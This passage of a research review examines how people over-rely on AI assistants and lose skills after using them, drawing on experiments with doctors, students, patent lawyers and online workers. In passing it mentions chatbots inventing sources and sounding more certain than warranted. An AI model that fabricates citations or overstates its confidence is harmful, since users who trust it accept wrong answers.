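*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) adapted the AI's help to the user's current trust in it. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant answered 30 questions, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

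The adapted version gave reasons why the AI might be wrong when trust was high, and reasons in its favour when trust was low. This reduced over-reliance and under-reliance combined by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses when trust was low did not reduce under-reliance. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The method needs people to keep reporting their trust, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it well from behaviour alone. At work, people would soon tire of reporting it, and they seldom learn the right answer straight away.

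### What the assistant can do itself

Chatbots tend to state things plainly, and people take plain statements as confident. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that training can make this worse, because human raters often prefer answers that sound certain. They recommend that assistants express uncertainty and explain their limits at the start, though they offer these recommendations mostly as proposals to be developed.

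Statements of uncertainty have had mixed results in experiments. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises one in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. Numerical confidence ratings have worked less well. In the meal experiment, a note giving the AI's confidence in its less certain suggestions made no detectable difference. In the Google DeepMind experiment, people over-relied on verdicts that came with a confidence score, even though those scores never exceeded 62%.

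*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) also directly tested naming what to check. The study gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI showed a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

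The group prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only compared with the group prompted to consider changes, not the group with no prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Their main conclusion, that this prompt works best, is therefore weak. Participants rated the combination of both prompts most helpful, although it did not measurably improve their checking.

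Pointing people to sources looks more promising. An experiment that Welzel and Vincent summarise found that explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more, while clickable sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This fits the results for quotes. However, sources don't help when the chatbot has invented them, which sometimes happens.

Park and colleagues used students' self-rated expertise to tailor the chatbot's answers, not to help the students catch errors. An assistant could use the same ratings to decide when to add a warning, but it would have to allow for people misjudging their own ability, as the least able participants did in the photograph experiment.

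An assistant could also refer the worker to an expert when it is likely to be wrong. The film experiments found that people who have an AI answer in front of them rarely decline to use it, so an automatic referral could catch cases that the worker would not. The closest test did the reverse, passing an AI's least certain cases to ordinary people. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the rest. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the voters also saw the quotes.

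Such a hand-off needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tried it across their wider range of questions and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, partly because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. In ultrasound, whether a clip was recorded automatically is a usable signal, since clips the nurse had to save by hand are much more likely to be poor.

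Suppose an assistant gives instructions for 100 jobs, gets 10 wrong, and uses its confidence scores to choose 15 jobs to refer to an expert, who corrects any errors. If the scores are good, those 15 jobs might include 7 of the errors, leaving 97 jobs right. If the scores are useless, the 15 will include 1.5 errors on average, leaving about 91 or 92 jobs right for the same amount of the expert's time.

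## What workers can do once the assistant is gone

When an AI assistant hands over a job because its answer is uncertain, often the only person there to do it is the worker. Assistants can also lose their connection, crash, or be used on a machine or patient unlike any in their training data. The outcome then depends on what carries over from the worker's time with the AI.

Carry-over probably also matters when the assistant is available. Suppose a worker gets 40% of jobs right alone and 85% by following an assistant that is available for 95% of jobs. Outages lower the average to about 83%. If relying on the assistant had cut the worker's own success rate to 30%, the average would fall by only another half a point. But when the assistant is available, a worker who catches and fixes 60% of its errors gets 6 more jobs in every 100 right than one who catches 20%, as in the earlier checking example.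 If people learn to spot errors in a task mainly by learning to do it, a worker who learns nothing will get far more jobs wrong because of missed errors than because of outages.

### Good examples and lost practice

An assistant may teach people the job by showing them good examples. New support agents who see what top performers would ask a customer may start asking the same questions on their own. According to *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), workers at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied kept part of their gains during outages of the assistant. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from outages at one company, not from a planned test.

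The assistant may also deprive people of practice they would have learned from. This idea goes back to research on movement. In 1984, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter reviewed experiments in which people practised a movement and were told afterwards how far off they had been. Frequent feedback helped during practice, but on a later test without feedback, people who had received it after every try often did worse than those who had received it less often. Salmoni and colleagues proposed what is now called the guidance hypothesis: feedback guides people to the right movement so reliably that they come to depend on it and don't learn to sense their own errors.

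Caption Guidance updates its feedback ten times a second. If the guidance hypothesis holds for ultrasound, a nurse could get good at raising the meter without getting better at recognising a heart. But in 2002, Gabriele Wulf and Charles Shea argued that findings from simple laboratory movements don't generalise to complex skills, which beginners may need a lot of guidance to learn.

### After a quarter of an hour with a chatbot

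In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the loss of practice in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants solved increasingly hard fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading-comprehension questions in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

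People given the assistant solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had it. The table shows the last three problems, which nobody had help with.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
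| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule excluded about a quarter of the people without AI and 3% of those with it. In the second version, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and 6 is the better estimate for fractions.

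Skipping measures persistence here because wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before, and people who never struggle may not find out what they can do. A worker whose pay or job depends on the result might give up less easily than an online volunteer.

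In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not be the only reason for the lower score. Those who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the people who never had it. It can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same kind of selection could explain part of the poor result among people who asked for answers. The groups had scored about the same on a test at the start, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed differences between them.

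*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles, has a similar result and the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Scores with the AI also overstated how well people would do without it.

### Practice scores and exam scores

A high-school mathematics trial published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025 compared answers with hints more directly, because the researchers assigned nearly 1,000 students to different ways of practising. Some used an open chatbot based on GPT-4 that would supply solutions, others used an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem, and the rest practised without AI. All then sat an exam without help.

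| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful. The tutor avoided the harm, but Tsipursky notes that it did not measurably improve exam results either. Students who used it more than doubled their practice scores but apparently learned about as much as they would have from ordinary practice. That may still be worthwhile for an employer, since the work done with the AI counts too.

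The trial doesn't show which feature of the tutor protected the students, because the two tools differed in more than one way. The students were also there to learn, while a worker who needs a machine running by noon may have little patience for a tutor that answers with a question.

### Less educated workers in Argentina

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found that the gain from an AI assistant partly lasted after the assistant was gone. They recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 and divided them by education. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree. Everyone got an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some people in each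 group, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With it, the difference was 0.139, so the assistant closed about three quarters of the gap. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group. Less educated people with AI therefore scored about 0.69 standard deviations above more educated people without it.

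Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions without the assistant, including one about the root cause of the problem. Among less educated people, those who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The more educated gained a little, but that could be chance. Among people who had used AI, a gap of 0.200 between the education groups reappeared. Most of the advantage on the main task therefore depended on having the assistant, and people kept only a small part of it afterwards.

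Cruces and colleagues also sorted the people with AI by how heavily they had used it and how much time and effort they had put into the task. Heavy users wrote good replies even with little effort. On the follow-up questions, only those who had both used the AI heavily and worked at the task did substantially better. This is probably because people who check the AI's diagnosis against the sources come to understand the problem, while those who paste in a finished reply have little to remember. But people chose how much effort to make, and conscientious people might have done better on the questions anyway.

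The Argentine results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they seem to. The Argentine follow-up asked about the problem people had just worked on, so a good explanation from the AI could help directly, while Liu and colleagues gave people new problems to solve themselves. The Argentine participants also had a reason to keep trying, because they could earn up to about $18 depending on how well they did, including on the follow-up. Cruces and colleagues treat their follow-up as a check on whether people had merely delegated the task, rather than as a general test of skill.

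### Three months of patent drafting

A Google trial comes closest to measuring whether AI changes people's skill at their actual job. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. The details below come from a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026). The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers an unreleased Google writing tool for three months, but not the other 43. The lawyers then wrote parts of patents for invented products. On the last task, everyone had to correct an AI-generated draft full of errors without using AI. Such errors include words like "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects.

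Attorneys from another firm graded everything without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (AI group, others) | Effect of having had the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft after about 10 days | AI group | 70, 35 | +0.34 standard deviations, more for juniors |
| Draft after about 90 days | AI group | 67, 31 | +0.38 standard deviations, more for juniors |
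| Correcting a flawed draft after about 90 days | Nobody | 62, 29 | +0.45 for seniors, none on average for juniors |

Seniors were lawyers with at least seven years' experience. Among the juniors, having used the tool led to more strong scores and more low ones, according to Google Research's summary, *Does better work always mean better workers?* Autor told *Fortune* that AI is a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). He explains that only people who already had a basic grasp of the work could use the AI to improve their own skills, which agrees with his earlier argument that AI guidance suits workers with foundational training. If he is right, people without that training may not improve their skills by using AI, but this trial did not include such people, since even the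 juniors were practising patent lawyers.

The evidence on juniors is limited, though, because only 24 of them finished the correction task, 17 who had used the tool and 7 who hadn't. If juniors' scores vary about as much as everyone else's, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is roughly ±0.9 standard deviations. That is twice the seniors' gain, so the juniors could have gained just as much without the trial detecting it. By the same rough calculation, the seniors' margin is about ±0.5, slightly more than their gain, though adjusting for other differences between the lawyers could narrow it. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 participants and planned correction tasks in both rounds. In the finished trial, lawyers did a correction task only at the end, so no earlier scores show whether the two groups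 of juniors started at the same level.

Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employs six of the seven researchers. The law firms all do patent work for Google. As in the HeartFocus trial, blind grading protects the scores from bias, but not the choice of tasks. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full programme. The two groups lost similar shares of their lawyers, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between them.

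### What separates gains from losses

Whether the AI gives answers or explanations seems to matter in most of these studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two experiments with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and had not worked significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes studied 211 people and found that those with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and kept most of the gain a week later. In both experiments, people who used the AI to do the work learned less than people who used it to understand the work. The mathematics trial is stronger evidence because researchers assigned the kind of help, while participants in these two experiments chose how to use the AI. In that trial,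 hints prevented a loss but did not produce a gain.

The worker's own effort may matter as much as the kind of help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with a board game played with discs. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it afterwards (a correlation of −0.31). Only those who explained their reasoning to the AI in at least 40% of their messages later did better than people who had never used it, by an average of 1.78 discs a game. Yet people who had used AI rated their success higher even after playing alone, so workers may be poor judges of whether an assistant has taught them anything.

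Workers might retain more skill from hands-on guidance than from a chatbot, because they still have to make every movement themselves, whereas a chatbot can do a whole written task. The few results fit this. Stanford residents who had carried guided ultrasound devices for two weeks scanned faster without guidance, and people who had used the Michigan headset later succeeded unaided at least as often as people who had used paper. In office work, Wiles and colleagues found no sign that BCG's consultants had learned more with ChatGPT than with the web, although the German apprentices understood their work at least as well with AI as without. Both hands-on trials were tiny, and neither shows what happens to someone who has followed an arrow every day for a year, which is the case of concern under the guidance hypothesis.

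Doctors who use AI may lose a skill they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several colonoscopy centres, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. AI may not be the cause, since other things may have changed over the same period. Non-experts don't have the skill to begin with, so the danger for them is what some medical educators call "never-skilling", doing the work for years without acquiring the skill.

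Very few studies run long enough to test what workers can do once the assistant is gone. Liu et al. and Cruces et al. both tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. According to Park's summary, Autor et al. say studies rarely combine months of AI use in real work with a credible test without AI and blind grading by experts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one study that lasted several weeks. People did better while the AI was helping them, but their accuracy at the start of each session, before the AI helped, did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items right after using the AI fell over the weeks.

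*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the longest record, which comes from a commercial learning platform and covers eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers inferred its effect by comparing problems that a chatbot could solve easily with ones it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work.
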